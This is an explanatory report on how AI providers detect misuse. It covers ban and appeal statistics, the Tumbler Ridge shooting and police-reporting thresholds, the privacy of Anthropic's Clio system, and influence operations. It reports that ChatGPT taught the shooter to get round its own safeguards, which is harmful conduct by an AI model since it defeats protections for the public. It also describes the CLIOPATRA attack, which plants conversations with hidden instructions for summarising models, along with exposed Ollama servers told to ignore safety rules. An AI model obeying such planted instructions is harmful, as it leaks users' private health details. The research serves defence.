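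| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned, as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Anthropic overturned 42,000 of the 11.4 million bans, or 0.37%. This figure doesn't measure the share of bans that were wrong, because about 96% were never appealed. If those bans were wrong as often as the appealed ones, Anthropic would have wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts.

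That number is probably too high, since someone running thousands of disposable spam accounts has little reason to appeal, while an innocent customer who needs an account for work has a strong one. But some innocent people will have given up or opened an account with another company, so 42,000 is probably too low.

It is also unclear why the share of successful appeals tripled. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or its reviewers may have become more lenient. Some decisions may also concern appeals from an earlier period. The company doesn't break these totals down by reason, and it also bans accounts opened from countries where it doesn't offer Claude. It's therefore impossible to tell from these figures how many bans involved manipulation, or how many of those were wrong.

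Appeals also say nothing about false negatives, because no scammer complains that a provider has failed to ban him.

Social media companies reverse a larger share of the decisions that users challenge than Anthropic does. The European Commission counts 165 million appeals through platforms' own complaint systems under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, of which 30% succeeded. *DSA appeals*, an analysis of the platforms' reports, puts TikTok's reversal rate at 46.2% and calls the reversal rate the closest thing the law provides to a "self-graded error rate". Many of these decisions concern single posts rather than whole accounts, so the difference in reversal rates doesn't show that Anthropic makes fewer mistakes.

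An outside reviewer may reach different conclusions from the company. Tech Buzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes* reports that more than three-quarters of the independent Appeals Centre's decisions went against the platforms. Some of those decisions were made by default because the platform never sent the disputed content. People who take a case to an outside body are also likely to feel strongly that they are right.

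OpenAI's figures are harder to use. Its *Trust & transparency* page gives the number of government requests and child safety reports, but no worldwide total for bans or appeals. OpenAI publishes separate data for the EU, but its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that these figures count warnings as suspensions and that one piece of content can lead to several recorded actions. Readers therefore can't calculate a rate of wrongful bans from the EU totals.

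### Reports to the authorities

AI companies already report some material to the authorities in large numbers. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American organisation that receives reports of child sexual abuse material. About 84% came from hash matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of an uploaded image with those of known abuse images. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports, although it has previously warned that several can concern the same user or image.

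A match with a known image is strong evidence by itself. Investigators have no comparable test for planned violence, because a novelist and someone planning an attack can describe the same shooting.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia, and then herself. The victims were her mother and 11-year-old half-brother, five pupils at the local secondary school and an education assistant. About 27 other people were injured.

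OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, described what happened in a letter to Canadian ministers. An automated system detected the account in June 2025, and human reviewers then considered whether it broke the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI closed the account but did not contact the police, because it saw no "credible and imminent planning".

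The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026), drawing on reporting by The Wall Street Journal, reports that about a dozen OpenAI employees reviewed the conversations, which described scenarios involving gun violence. Some saw signs of an imminent risk to others and recommended contacting the police, but the company's leaders decided against it.

After the ban, she used ChatGPT through a second account. OpenAI had a system for recognising banned users who come back, but the company discovered this account only after the police released her name. It then shared the account with the police.

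The Next Web's argument that detection worked and the failure came afterwards is fair for the first account but not for the second. Nobody can know whether a report in June would have prevented the attack, since that would have depended on what the police found and what the law allowed them to do. The province's premier, David Eby, said OpenAI had the opportunity to prevent it (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police.

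Much about the conversations is still disputed or not public. A lawsuit by an injured girl's family alleges that ChatGPT helped with the planning. Vennavally-Rao (2026) reported in September, in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*, that an American journalist had revealed some of the exchanges and learned that the chatbot taught the shooter to get round its safeguards.

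### When should a company tell the police?

OpenAI's old test for telling the police required credible and imminent planning. Under the new test, the company tells the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", even if the user never mentions a target, a method or a time. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account under the new test.

The new test's wording still leaves a lot to judgment. The employees who wanted to call the police in 2025 reportedly saw an imminent risk of serious harm, which is close to that wording, but their leaders interpreted the same conversations differently. OpenAI says that mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases.

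O'Leary also wrote that this work with experts began several months before her letter, and so before the attack. Her letter does not mention any review of accounts that OpenAI had already banned under the old test. A lower threshold can't help with those accounts unless someone reviews them again.

Providers have good reasons to report more cases to the police. A banned user can open another account, and nobody outside the company learns about the concern. The police may also know things the provider doesn't, such as earlier threats or access to guns, so a conversation that seems ambiguous to the provider might alarm the police. And the possible harm is so great that many people would accept a large number of unnecessary enquiries to prevent it.

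But the number of unnecessary enquiries could be very large. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that more than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week. If one in a million were planning an attack, that would be 900 people. A detector that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the other users would flag 810 attackers and about 900,000 innocent people. Even if human reviewers then cleared 99% of the innocent people and reported 90% of the attackers, the police would hear about 729 attackers and about 9,000 people who had planned nothing.

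Some of those 9,000 might meet armed officers at the door because of a short story or an angry joke. Filters also misread some dialects more often than others, so speakers of those dialects could face more of these visits. People who expect to be reported may stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts, including people it might have calmed down or encouraged to see a doctor. In *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*, Al-Sibai describes users' anger at learning that OpenAI scans chats and may pass threats to the police.

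The case for reporting this account seems strong, because several people who had read the conversations wanted to report it. It is much harder to say how far the reporting threshold should be lowered in general. That depends on how many other accounts OpenAI banned for similar conversations, and how many of those users went on to hurt anyone.

The figures on OpenAI's transparency page leave out its referrals to the police, so readers can't tell from them how often the company contacts the police or how often it is right to. The figures do cover requests from the authorities, including 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026 and ten in the previous six months. OpenAI disclosed data in response to one of those ten.

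For some users, OpenAI has an option between a ban and a call to the police. It may alert the parents of a teenager with a linked account if its systems and reviewers detect signs of acute distress, without sharing the conversations. In April it was also planning to let adults name a trusted contact. These alerts seem better suited to people who may harm themselves than to people who may attack someone else, especially when the likely target is at home.

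### What Canadian law may require

Canada had no law that required AI companies to report such threats when Altman apologised. In June 2026, the federal government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act. The bill covers large social media platforms and AI chatbots, and would create a Digital Safety Commission to enforce it.

As introduced, the bill does not create a duty to call the police. The Government of British Columbia (2026) welcomed the bill but criticized it for lacking a clear national threshold for reporting credible threats of violence. The commission could issue guidance on when services should contact the police (GALA, *New digital safety regime raises the bar for social media platforms*). Chatbot services would also have to be open about their thresholds for reporting a crisis (To Do Canada, *What Bill C-34 could mean for children under 16 on social media*).

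One national threshold would mean that companies no longer decide for themselves when to report a user, but it could also encourage them to report too much. The bill allows fines of up to C$20 million or 5% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. If Parliament added a reporting duty with penalties on that scale, a company would risk a huge fine for failing to report someone and perhaps no penalty for reporting a harmless novelist. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) describes a similar worry that platforms, to avoid fines, might remove hate speech too readily.

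A reporting duty could also have the opposite effect, because a company that had to report every threat it found, but didn't have to look for any, could reduce its legal risk by looking less. Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* explains that the bill would not generally require services to search for harmful content.

Any such duty would also raise constitutional questions. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a statement on the bill's effects on rights, already lists freedom of expression and protection against unreasonable searches among the rights at stake. A law that made companies pass private conversations to the police would probably test both further.

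The bill was still before a parliamentary committee on 5 December 2026. MediaPolicy.ca expects the committee to turn to amendments in the new year, and the responsible minister has said he is open to them.

Without waiting for Parliament, British Columbia announced a lawsuit in September against OpenAI in California for failing to tell the police about threats (Rossland Telegraph, *Attorney General's statement on B.C. filing legal action against OpenAI*, 2026). Days later, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reported that the province had asked Ottawa to change the criminal law to make AI companies accountable. Several victims and their families are suing too.

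The province's independent privacy commissioner is separately investigating whether ChatGPT used personal information appropriately in its replies to the shooter, including replies that might have influenced her behaviour. The office first asked OpenAI for details in February, and in September ordered the company to produce documents. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026) reports that OpenAI has asked the province's Supreme Court to review that order.

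## Can conversations be analysed without exposing the people in them?

To stop the scammer who writes to Carol and ten other women, a provider has to trace a pattern in many conversations back to one account. The same ability would let its staff find out which account asked about a secret pregnancy. Removing that ability would protect the pregnant user, but the provider could no longer identify the scammer.

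Anthropic handles this conflict by running Clio under two sets of rules, strict ones for research and looser ones for catching abuse. Most of the public evidence on privacy is about Clio under the strict rules.

### Clio's four privacy layers

Suppose a baker in a village of 100 people asks Claude how to tell his children that their mother, Anna, has multiple sclerosis. Anthropic counts more than Anna's name as private. Anything that points to a small group, such as a village of that size, counts too. Clio has four layers of protection:

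1. A model summarises the conversation without private details, perhaps as "explain a parent's illness to children".
2. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
3. Another model writes the group's title and description, again under instructions to leave out private details.
4. A final model reads the descriptions and removes any group that still reveals something private.

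Anthropic tested these layers on 5,000 conversations. A model rated the text at each stage from 1 (identifies a person or a very small group) to 5 (identifies nobody), with 3 or more counting as acceptable. About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2, compared with 1.5% of the summaries produced by the first layer, and no group description scored below 4.

That is a good result from a small test. If groups averaged 100 conversations, 5,000 conversations would make about 50 groups, and finding no failures in 50 groups is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 6%. The rating model was 98% accurate on 1,237 test descriptions, but the ones containing private information were made by adding invented personal details to ordinary descriptions. A stray name or address is probably easier to spot than a revealing combination of ordinary facts.

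Anthropic does not claim a mathematical guarantee of privacy, which it considers difficult to give for a system that produces such detailed text. Three of the four layers rely on a model following instructions, and different models can miss the same problems. Liu and colleagues add that instructions may work with one model but fail with its successor. The audit used ordinary conversations and none written to defeat the layers.

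### Summaries that quote people

The simplest leak occurs when a summary copies what someone typed. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) measured this by planting invented email addresses, phone numbers and similar strings, called "canaries", in 3,000 artificial conversations. A program then grouped the conversations by topic and described each group by quoting examples from it. Of the 52 groups that contained canaries, 50 (96.2%) had at least one in their published description. Only 51 of the 1,835 individual canaries leaked, because each description quoted only a few conversations.

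Mehta then withheld groups with fewer than 25 conversations and deleted anything that looked like an identifier. No canaries leaked, but the number of published groups fell from 54 to 32. The absence of leaks means little because the deletion rules included patterns for the canaries themselves. The rules would miss an identifying description such as "the only baker in the village". The 96.2% shows the risk of a careless design, but it doesn't estimate Clio's own leaks because Clio paraphrases instead of quoting.

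### An attack with planted conversations

*CLIOPATRA* tests the layers against a deliberate attack. Its imagined attacker wants to learn which disease a particular person discussed with a chatbot. The attacker knows the person's age, gender and one symptom, has a list of possible diseases and can read the published group descriptions. The attacker also plants conversations that resemble the person's and contain hidden instructions for the models that write the summaries.

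The researchers attacked their own copy of Clio, not Anthropic's system. They mixed artificial medical chats with 1,000 real ones from a public collection and ran the copy on four families of models. Someone guessing from the age, gender and symptom alone would have named the right disease 22% of the time.

| Models running the copy | Correct when the attacker always guessed | Chats on which a cautious attacker answered | Correct among those answers |
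|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 81% | 65% | 98.4% |
| Gemma | 44% | 19% | 100% |
| LLaMA | 42% | 20% | 100% |
| Claude | 39% | 17% | 100% |

The paper's headline figure of 65% comes from Qwen, a model family that Anthropic does not use. The Claude version is closer to the real system, but the attacker still learned some people's diseases with near certainty. The attack's success rate fell as the copy processed more chats. With 100,000 chats and five known symptoms, the attack on the Claude version worked for 2% of targets.

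These tests left out Clio's final layer, so the researchers tried it separately on 163 descriptions that had revealed a disease. It flagged none of them and gave more than half a perfect score of 5. The stated reasons were that age and gender are common facts and that the descriptions contained no names. A stranger couldn't identify someone from those details, but a colleague who already knows the 47-year-old with the cough could.

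One of the three authors helped develop Urania, Google's alternative to Clio, so the team was not entirely neutral. But a program checked each guess against the known disease, so the results do not depend on anyone's opinion.

### Anthropic's reply

In August 2026, Anthropic published results from a pilot in which three outside research groups used Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, to study about 250,000 conversations each. The researchers saw only grouped results, according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). Before releasing these results, Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify someone from them.

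They could not identify anyone, but they did link one group to a popular open-source project because the group's description repeated distinctive phrases from the software. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) says the company will raise its minimum group sizes substantially in response.

The specialists examined finished results, so their audit does not show whether an attack using planted conversations would work. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult to be worth the reward. The attacker would not know when researchers were sampling conversations or what they were studying, and the planted chats would have to be randomly selected and then get past human review. *CLIOPATRA* replies that an outside researcher, or a researcher's acquaintance, might know the study's design in advance.

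A rough calculation supports both sides. Suppose a study samples 250,000 conversations out of 100 million, or one in 400. An attacker would need to plant about 20,000 chats to get 50 into the sample. That is feasible, given that Anthropic has accused rivals of running about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. But each of the target's conversations would have only a one-in-400 chance of being sampled. An attacker interested in one person would nearly always fail, while one with thousands of targets might learn something about a few of them.

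### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change what an analysis publishes, whatever the attacker knows or plants. The analysis adds random noise to its results, so that they come out almost the same with or without that record. Formally, take two sets of conversations, D and D′, that differ by a single conversation. An analysis M is differentially private if, for every set of possible results S:

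Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and smaller values protect more. δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions, which some systems set to zero. If ε is 0.04 and δ is zero, adding the baker's conversation can multiply the chance of any result by at most about 1.04. A 10% chance that the report mentions multiple sclerosis could rise to 10.4%. At ε = 5, the limit is about 148.

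Urania adds noise at three points. It places the centres of its groups with a noisy version of k-means, then drops groups whose size, after adding noise, is too small. Next, a model chooses up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200, and Urania adds noise to the keyword counts. The model that writes the group's title receives only the most common keywords, not the conversations, so an instruction planted in a conversation cannot make it repeat someone's medical history.

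Keywords leave out a lot. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, someone asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. Their simplified copy of Clio labelled the conversation's group "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania, which works from keywords, produced "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology".

Stronger privacy also removed whole topics from the summaries. At the weakest setting, Urania's summaries covered 72% of the topics that the copy of Clio found, but at the strongest they covered 8%, and the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. Even the strongest setting has a total ε of about 5.

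Much stricter settings can work on very large services. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) used Urania on 2.1 million conversations in which people made images with Google's Gemini. They kept ε at or below 0.04 for everything they published and still described about 800 groups. Random sampling probably helped, since most conversations never entered the analysis.

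That guarantee covers a single conversation, and it weakens as one person contributes more of them. Under the standard rule for combining records, someone with 50 conversations in the data would have an effective ε of up to 2 and a multiplier of about 7. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) proposes capping each user's total contribution instead. The method adds up how much text concerns each subject on a list fixed in advance, so an analyst could track "requests for money" from month to month. It would miss any scam that nobody had put on the list, whereas Clio was built to discover patterns nobody anticipated.

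*CLIOPATRA* also tested its attack on a version of Urania with an ε of 25, at which the formula guarantees almost no privacy. Even so, when Claude models ran the system, the cautious attacker's answers were right only 48% of the time, compared with 100% against Clio.

### Why strong privacy hides a lone abuser

Suppose a provider counts the accounts that have sent love letters to ten or more people and adds random noise to the total before publishing it, using an ε of 0.1 per account. The noise typically shifts the total by about 10. The provider sets an alarm to go off when the noisy total reaches about 39, a level that noise alone would reach 1% of the time. For simplicity, assume that no innocent account has sent love letters to that many people.

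| Scam accounts | Chance that the alarm goes off |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 1.1% |
| 10 | 2.7% |
| 40 | 54% |
| 100 | 99.9% |

A single scammer is almost impossible to detect, and better software would not help. The formula caps the chance of detection at 1% × e^0.1, or 1.1%, for any analysis with the same privacy and false-alarm rate, so the scammer gets the same protection as the baker. A ring of 100 accounts does show up, but the provider learns only that the ring exists. To close the accounts, someone has to look at data without the noise.

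Kearns, Roth and colleagues (2015), in *Privacy for the Protected (Only)*, proposed guaranteeing privacy only to innocent people. Their method starts from a known target, such as a terrorist suspect, and investigates that person's contacts. When it runs out of contacts to follow, it ranks the remaining people by how closely they are connected to the targets found so far, and adds noise to the ranking. The resulting list of targets reveals little about whom any innocent person knows. In tests on two large social networks, the method found almost as many targets as a search without noise.

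A provider could adapt this to search outward from one banned account. But the investigators would still see everybody's connections, and some innocent people would still be investigated. The method also assumes that an investigation always correctly determines who is a target, but reviewers of chat transcripts often cannot be sure.

### The surveillance objection

The first argument for monitoring is that it could help people like Carol, who never agreed to be a scammer's target and cannot protect themselves by changing their own privacy settings. Anthropic argues that tests before release cannot anticipate every misuse, and that machine summaries spare staff from reading large numbers of private chats. Publishing grouped results also lets outsiders learn how people use AI.

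The strongest objection is that a company could later use the system for other purposes. A tool that groups spam requests can just as easily group questions about protests, abortion or leaving a religion. A government could demand the results, or the conversations behind them. Anthropic limits access and does not let Clio sort conversations by location, but Clio does sort them by language, which can be nearly as revealing for a small minority. Anthropic could drop these limits, or a court could override them.

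Differential privacy does not remove this danger. It protects people from readers of the published report, but the company still holds the original conversations. It also does little to protect groups. A perfectly private report showing that one town's residents often ask about illegal abortions could bring the police to that town without exposing any single conversation.

People may also stop asking for help if they think someone is watching. Mehta lists domestic violence, drug use, immigration problems and whistleblowing among the subjects users might avoid. This is plausible, but Mehta did not measure it, and a provider would struggle to count questions that people never asked. Anthropic accepts that Clio could damage users' trust and says it published the system's details partly for this reason.

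Openness helps only if the descriptions are complete. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* says that Clio never analyses "any specific individual or customer's behavior". That is true of research runs but not of safety runs. The two uses also overlap, because Anthropic passes grouped results to its safety team when a research run reveals violations.

The objection seems stronger against tracing accounts and keeping conversations for years than against counting topics. A provider could address part of it by requiring a specific suspicion before anyone traces a group to its accounts, recording each search, and letting an outside auditor inspect the records. The Imperial College audit covered only the results that Anthropic released to researchers, not the safety runs, where the risk to an innocent user is greater.

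### How long companies keep conversations

A provider can search only the conversations it has kept, and a hacker or a court can obtain only those from it. OpenAI keeps nothing for some business customers, and Anthropic keeps some business data for 30 days. For consumers who let Anthropic train on their chats, the company extended the period to five years in August 2025, according to a summary by Plushcap (2025). It said this was partly to improve the classifiers that detect harmful use. A comparison by ConductAtlas shows that Anthropic has since replaced its privacy policy, effective 8 July 2026, so the consumer rules may have changed.

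Keeping conversations for thirty days would cover much of a romance scam that lasts several weeks. Keeping them for five years would let a provider compare new scams with old ones, but the provider would also still have the baker's questions about his wife's illness long after anyone needed them.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to have a legal basis for using personal data and to keep the data no longer than their purpose requires, but it sets no fixed number of days. It does not cover truly anonymous data. Draft guidelines from the European Data Protection Board set three conditions for anonymity: nobody should be able to single out one person's record, link it to information held elsewhere or infer something specific about that person. Anthropic uses these guidelines as a standard for its research releases.

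Clio's research results may meet these conditions, but the results of a safety run cannot, because the run is meant to lead staff to an account. A provider that searches for abusers in Europe therefore has to justify the search and the storage under the full rules.

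## What escapes detection, and does detection reduce harm?

A provider cannot search conversations it did not keep, and OpenAI has promised some business customers that it will not retain theirs. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing can still look for patterns in these customers' requests, but OpenAI learns only the type and severity of a problem, and the customer has to investigate. That should work well when a bank's chatbot has one abusive user, but badly when the customer is the abuser and would have to investigate itself.

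Anthropic has moved in the same direction, dropping its 30-day retention rule for its strongest models less than three months after introducing it, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. It planned to start phasing in a replacement this autumn that combines automated monitoring with the option for customers to store the monitoring data in their own cloud. Documented cases of misuse by customers whose conversations aren't retained are hard to find, because those conversations would be the evidence.

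### Models and places that no provider can watch

Anyone can download an open model and run it on their own machine, and a Russian network called CopyCop very likely does. By mid-September 2025 it had set up more than 300 websites that year, most of them posing as local news outlets, according to Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025). The security company's analysts think CopyCop writes its articles with versions of Meta's Llama 3 that have had their safety training removed. One clue was a model's confused reply to its instructions, published in one of the network's articles. Another was a television interview with the man who very likely runs the sites, in which a script on screen used Ollama, a program for running models locally.

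In May 2024, analysts believed that CopyCop used OpenAI's technology (The Next Web, 2024). If they were right, the switch had a drawback, because removing a model's safety training can make it follow instructions less reliably, as Recorded Future points out. This may explain the stray replies. The network expanded anyway, and its stories routinely spread across several platforms or into mainstream media. Open models have improved since then, so the drawback is probably smaller now.

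It is hard to say how many people run models for such purposes. Over 293 days, *Silent Brothers*, by SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,108 machines in 130 countries running Ollama and open to the internet. At least 201 had standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safety rules. Most of the owners may be hobbyists who chose the wrong setting, and the scan could not detect private machines. But a spammer who finds an open machine can use it for free without any provider noticing.

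People also divide their work among several companies' AI tools. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian group that had ChatGPT write scripts and then descriptions of each scene, apparently to paste into another company's video generator. OpenAI could not confirm which one. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) notes that the company increasingly finds groups using more than one model.

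A provider can see a whole conversation and still lose track of the text afterwards. Anthropic banned four accounts whose users wrote copy for Russian state media, including Sputnik and RT. It matched some of the text to published items, one of them a Telegram post with about 2,000 views, but could not tell what share of the outlets' output had passed through Claude.

### The campaign that ChatGPT refused to plan

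In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who became prime minister soon afterwards. She had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia. OpenAI published the case in February 2026.

The plan had six parts:

- post and amplify negative comments about Takaichi
- attack her position on immigration, partly through complaints to politicians from fake foreign residents
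- stir up anger about the cost of living
- accuse her of far-right leanings
- direct anger at American tariffs, to distract from Japan's relations with China
- spread positive comments about life in Inner Mongolia

ChatGPT refused, and the user stopped for a while. At the end of October, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The report covered every part of the plan except Inner Mongolia. It also named a hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont".

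Investigators searched for the hashtag and found it on X, the art site Pixiv and the blogging service Blogspot, alongside cartoons of Takaichi that OpenAI's models do not appear to have made. Many of the accounts were created in late October. Hardly anyone had seen the posts. The most popular cartoon on Pixiv had 108 views, and no video on the YouTube channel the investigators found had more than four.

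The user's other reports described a much larger effort, which the user called "cyber special operations", with 300 operators in one province, similar teams elsewhere and more than 100 tactics. The user also claimed that the teams had experimented with DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that the teams could run themselves. OpenAI could not verify the claim about the models, but some of the other claims matched public evidence. For example, the user described a fake obituary and gravestone photos for Jie Lijian, a living dissident, and Voice of America had reported on such a hoax in 2023.

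Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) carries a Chinese denial of any knowledge of the matter.

### What the refusal and the ban achieved

The refusal did not stop the campaign, and it can't have delayed it by more than about two weeks. It may have made the campaign clumsier. In November, accounts began using a version of the hashtag in more natural Japanese, which ChatGPT could probably have supplied at the start. So few people read the posts that the awkward wording might not have mattered.

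The ban took away a tool for editing reports, a small loss for an organisation with hundreds of staff and apparently its own models. It also stopped OpenAI from observing the operation. If OpenAI had closed the account right after the refusal, it would have missed the status report and probably the hashtag. A provider therefore has some reason to watch a suspicious account before closing it, although the account's victims may suffer more harm in the meantime.

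Social media companies seem to have done more damage to the campaign. The user said these companies removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days.

Earlier publicity had not stopped this kind of work. The user's reports led investigators to a website that OpenAI had exposed in May 2024 as part of Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese influence operation. Meta had publicly tied Spamouflage to people associated with Chinese law enforcement in 2023.

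The low view counts are also weak evidence that the operation did little harm. In one update, the user recorded more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150, or 0.3%, drew over 300 shares or comments. That is a poor result for propaganda, but some of the operation's tactics didn't need a wide audience. According to the user, operators also posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident that their public statements had broken the law. Some dissidents had posted less or given up entirely, according to the reports, and OpenAI cautions against taking those claims lightly.

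### Do banned operators come back?

Some operations resume after being disrupted. OpenAI first disrupted "Stop News" in 2024, but in 2025 its operators were again writing for the same fake news outlets in Africa and the UK. The group appears to be a marketing company that also advertises unlicensed gambling, so it probably has paying clients and a reason to continue.

But the operators had changed their methods. They made far fewer images with OpenAI's tools, and VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign influence, saw their use of AI images fall sharply after OpenAI and Meta published reports on the operators. They moved towards short videos with an AI newsreader. These videos averaged about 5,100 views on YouTube, and the operators' main X account had 172 followers. OpenAI found no sign that the videos had spread further.

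Other cases also suggest that account bans have limits. Anthropic expects the Bangladeshi operator with 29 accounts to try again, and has built detectors around that person's habits. The Kenyan case began when OpenAI told Anthropic about repeat offenders on OpenAI's service, so sharing data can help when people move between companies or use several at once. The Tumbler Ridge shooter opened a second ChatGPT account that OpenAI did not notice in time. Banning ChatGPT accounts also leaves the rest of an operation in place. The Council on Foreign Relations found that the Burke Institute's website was still publishing after OpenAI exposed it.

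None of this measures how often banned users return, because companies can only describe the ones they catch. Someone who returns more carefully and isn't caught looks the same in the records as someone who gave up. A provider could publish the share of banned users it recognises again within, say, 90 days, which would give a minimum for the true rate.

### Why threat reports can't be added up

A case appears in a threat report only if the provider noticed it, had time to investigate it and chose to publish it. Anthropic's September report contains nine influence operations, and the company banned 11.4 million accounts for various reasons in the first half of 2026, but neither figure shows how many manipulators it never caught.

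Trends are just as hard to interpret. If next year's report has 18 influence operations, the reason may be twice as much misuse, twice as many investigators, or an editorial decision to publish more, shorter case studies.

The published cases probably also overrepresent careless people. They include the operator of "fake_news_3.py" and the scammers who gave their occupation as "scammer". A propagandist who only asks for translations of bland sentences is much less likely to appear in a report.

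Most of the published operations reached few people, and there are at least three possible reasons.

| Explanation | What we would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Providers stop campaigns early | Similar campaigns reach more people when providers catch them later |
| Most campaigns are weak | Campaigns that nobody interrupts also stay small |
| Successful campaigns escape notice | Outsiders find large campaigns, and old records show that they used the provider's model |

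All three may be partly true. "Stop News" supports the second, because it still had a tiny following on X after more than a year of work, although OpenAI had interrupted it. CopyCop shows that some campaigns reach large audiences without a commercial provider. A provider's own cases, which mostly reached few people, therefore understate what propagandists can do.

"Dark Clark" is the best evidence for the third. According to NPR, it reached prominent people, and the operators' reports to their bosses revealed campaigns that nobody had attributed to Russia. If the operators had written those reports in an ordinary word processor, OpenAI might never have found them.

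A provider could test the third explanation by searching its own records for every large campaign that journalists and governments uncover in a year. The share it had already caught would be informative, even though outsiders miss campaigns too. This only works if the provider still has the records.

### Four ways to estimate what was missed

Testers can measure a provider's detection rate with **planted accounts**, which they use to run invented scams against invented victims without telling the investigators. If the provider catches 40 of 50, its detection rate is about 80%, with a margin of error from roughly 67% to 89%. The University of Zurich's secret experiment was an unplanned test of this kind for Reddit, which removed 21 of the 34 accounts, or 62%. Because testers imitate scams they already know about, a high detection rate on last year's scams is weak evidence of how well the provider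 detects this year's.

**Blind samples.** Reviewers read a random selection of conversations or accounts without knowing which ones the detector flagged. This can find misuse that nobody thought to imitate, but it takes a lot of reading when misuse is rare. In the earlier example of 100 million conversations, the detector missed 1,000 cases among about 99 million unflagged conversations, so reviewers would have to read about 990,000 unflagged conversations to expect to find ten missed cases.

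Reviewers can save time by reading more of the conversations that nearly triggered the detector. Suppose they read 10,000 from the top-scoring 1% of unflagged conversations and find five cases, which suggests about 500 in that group. They then read 10,000 from the other 99% and find none. That group could still contain as many as 29,000 cases, because finding none in n random conversations only rules out rates above about 3/n (with 95% confidence). A scammer's good-morning messages would mostly be in this low-scoring group, where the estimate is least certain. Reviewers should also read whole accounts where they can, since they would learn little from a single message to Carol.

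**Overlap between detectors.** Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method works for misuse. Suppose one detector finds 60 campaigns, another finds 50, and 20 are on both lists. The first detector found 20 of the second one's 50, or 40%. If it also finds 40% of all campaigns, its 60 finds imply a total of 150:

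N = (60 × 50) / 20 = 150

The two lists together contain 90 different campaigns, so about 60 are missing from both. With numbers this small, chance alone could put the total anywhere from about 110 to 185.

The calculation assumes that the detectors are independent and that every campaign has a similar chance of being caught. Real detectors tend to catch the same careless people, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. If another 500 campaigns were too discreet for either detector to find, the lists would be the same and the estimate would still be 150.

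Errors can also push the estimate up. If ten of the campaigns unique to each list were false positives, the correct estimate would be 50 × 40 / 20 = 100. Two detectors that specialise in different languages would rarely find the same campaigns, which would also inflate the estimate. If the provider bans everyone the first detector finds before the second one runs, the lists won't overlap at all, so both detectors need to search the same saved data.

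This method is best combined with others that use different evidence. A provider searching its conversations and a journalist searching public websites make different mistakes, though both will miss an operation that leaves few traces anywhere.

**Outside audits.** A company that tests itself can choose easy tests and keep bad results private. An independent auditor could plant test accounts, draw samples and publish what detection missed as well as what it caught. The audit would need special arrangements for customers who hold their own data, because the provider could not hand over their conversations. The Imperial College specialists who examined Anthropic's research results were looking for privacy leaks, not missed abuse. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have used any of these four methods to publish an estimate of how much manipulation it misses.

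Even a good estimate of missed misuse would not show how much harm detection prevents. To measure that, a provider would have to compare what happens to similar operations with and without a ban. With low-stakes spam, it could randomly choose between closing an account at once and limiting it for a month, then count how many of the spammer's links appear on public websites. It would be unethical to do that with the man writing to Carol. For scams, the provider could instead check whether those that began just after a detector upgrade took less money than those that began just before. Banks and victims would have to supply the loss figures.
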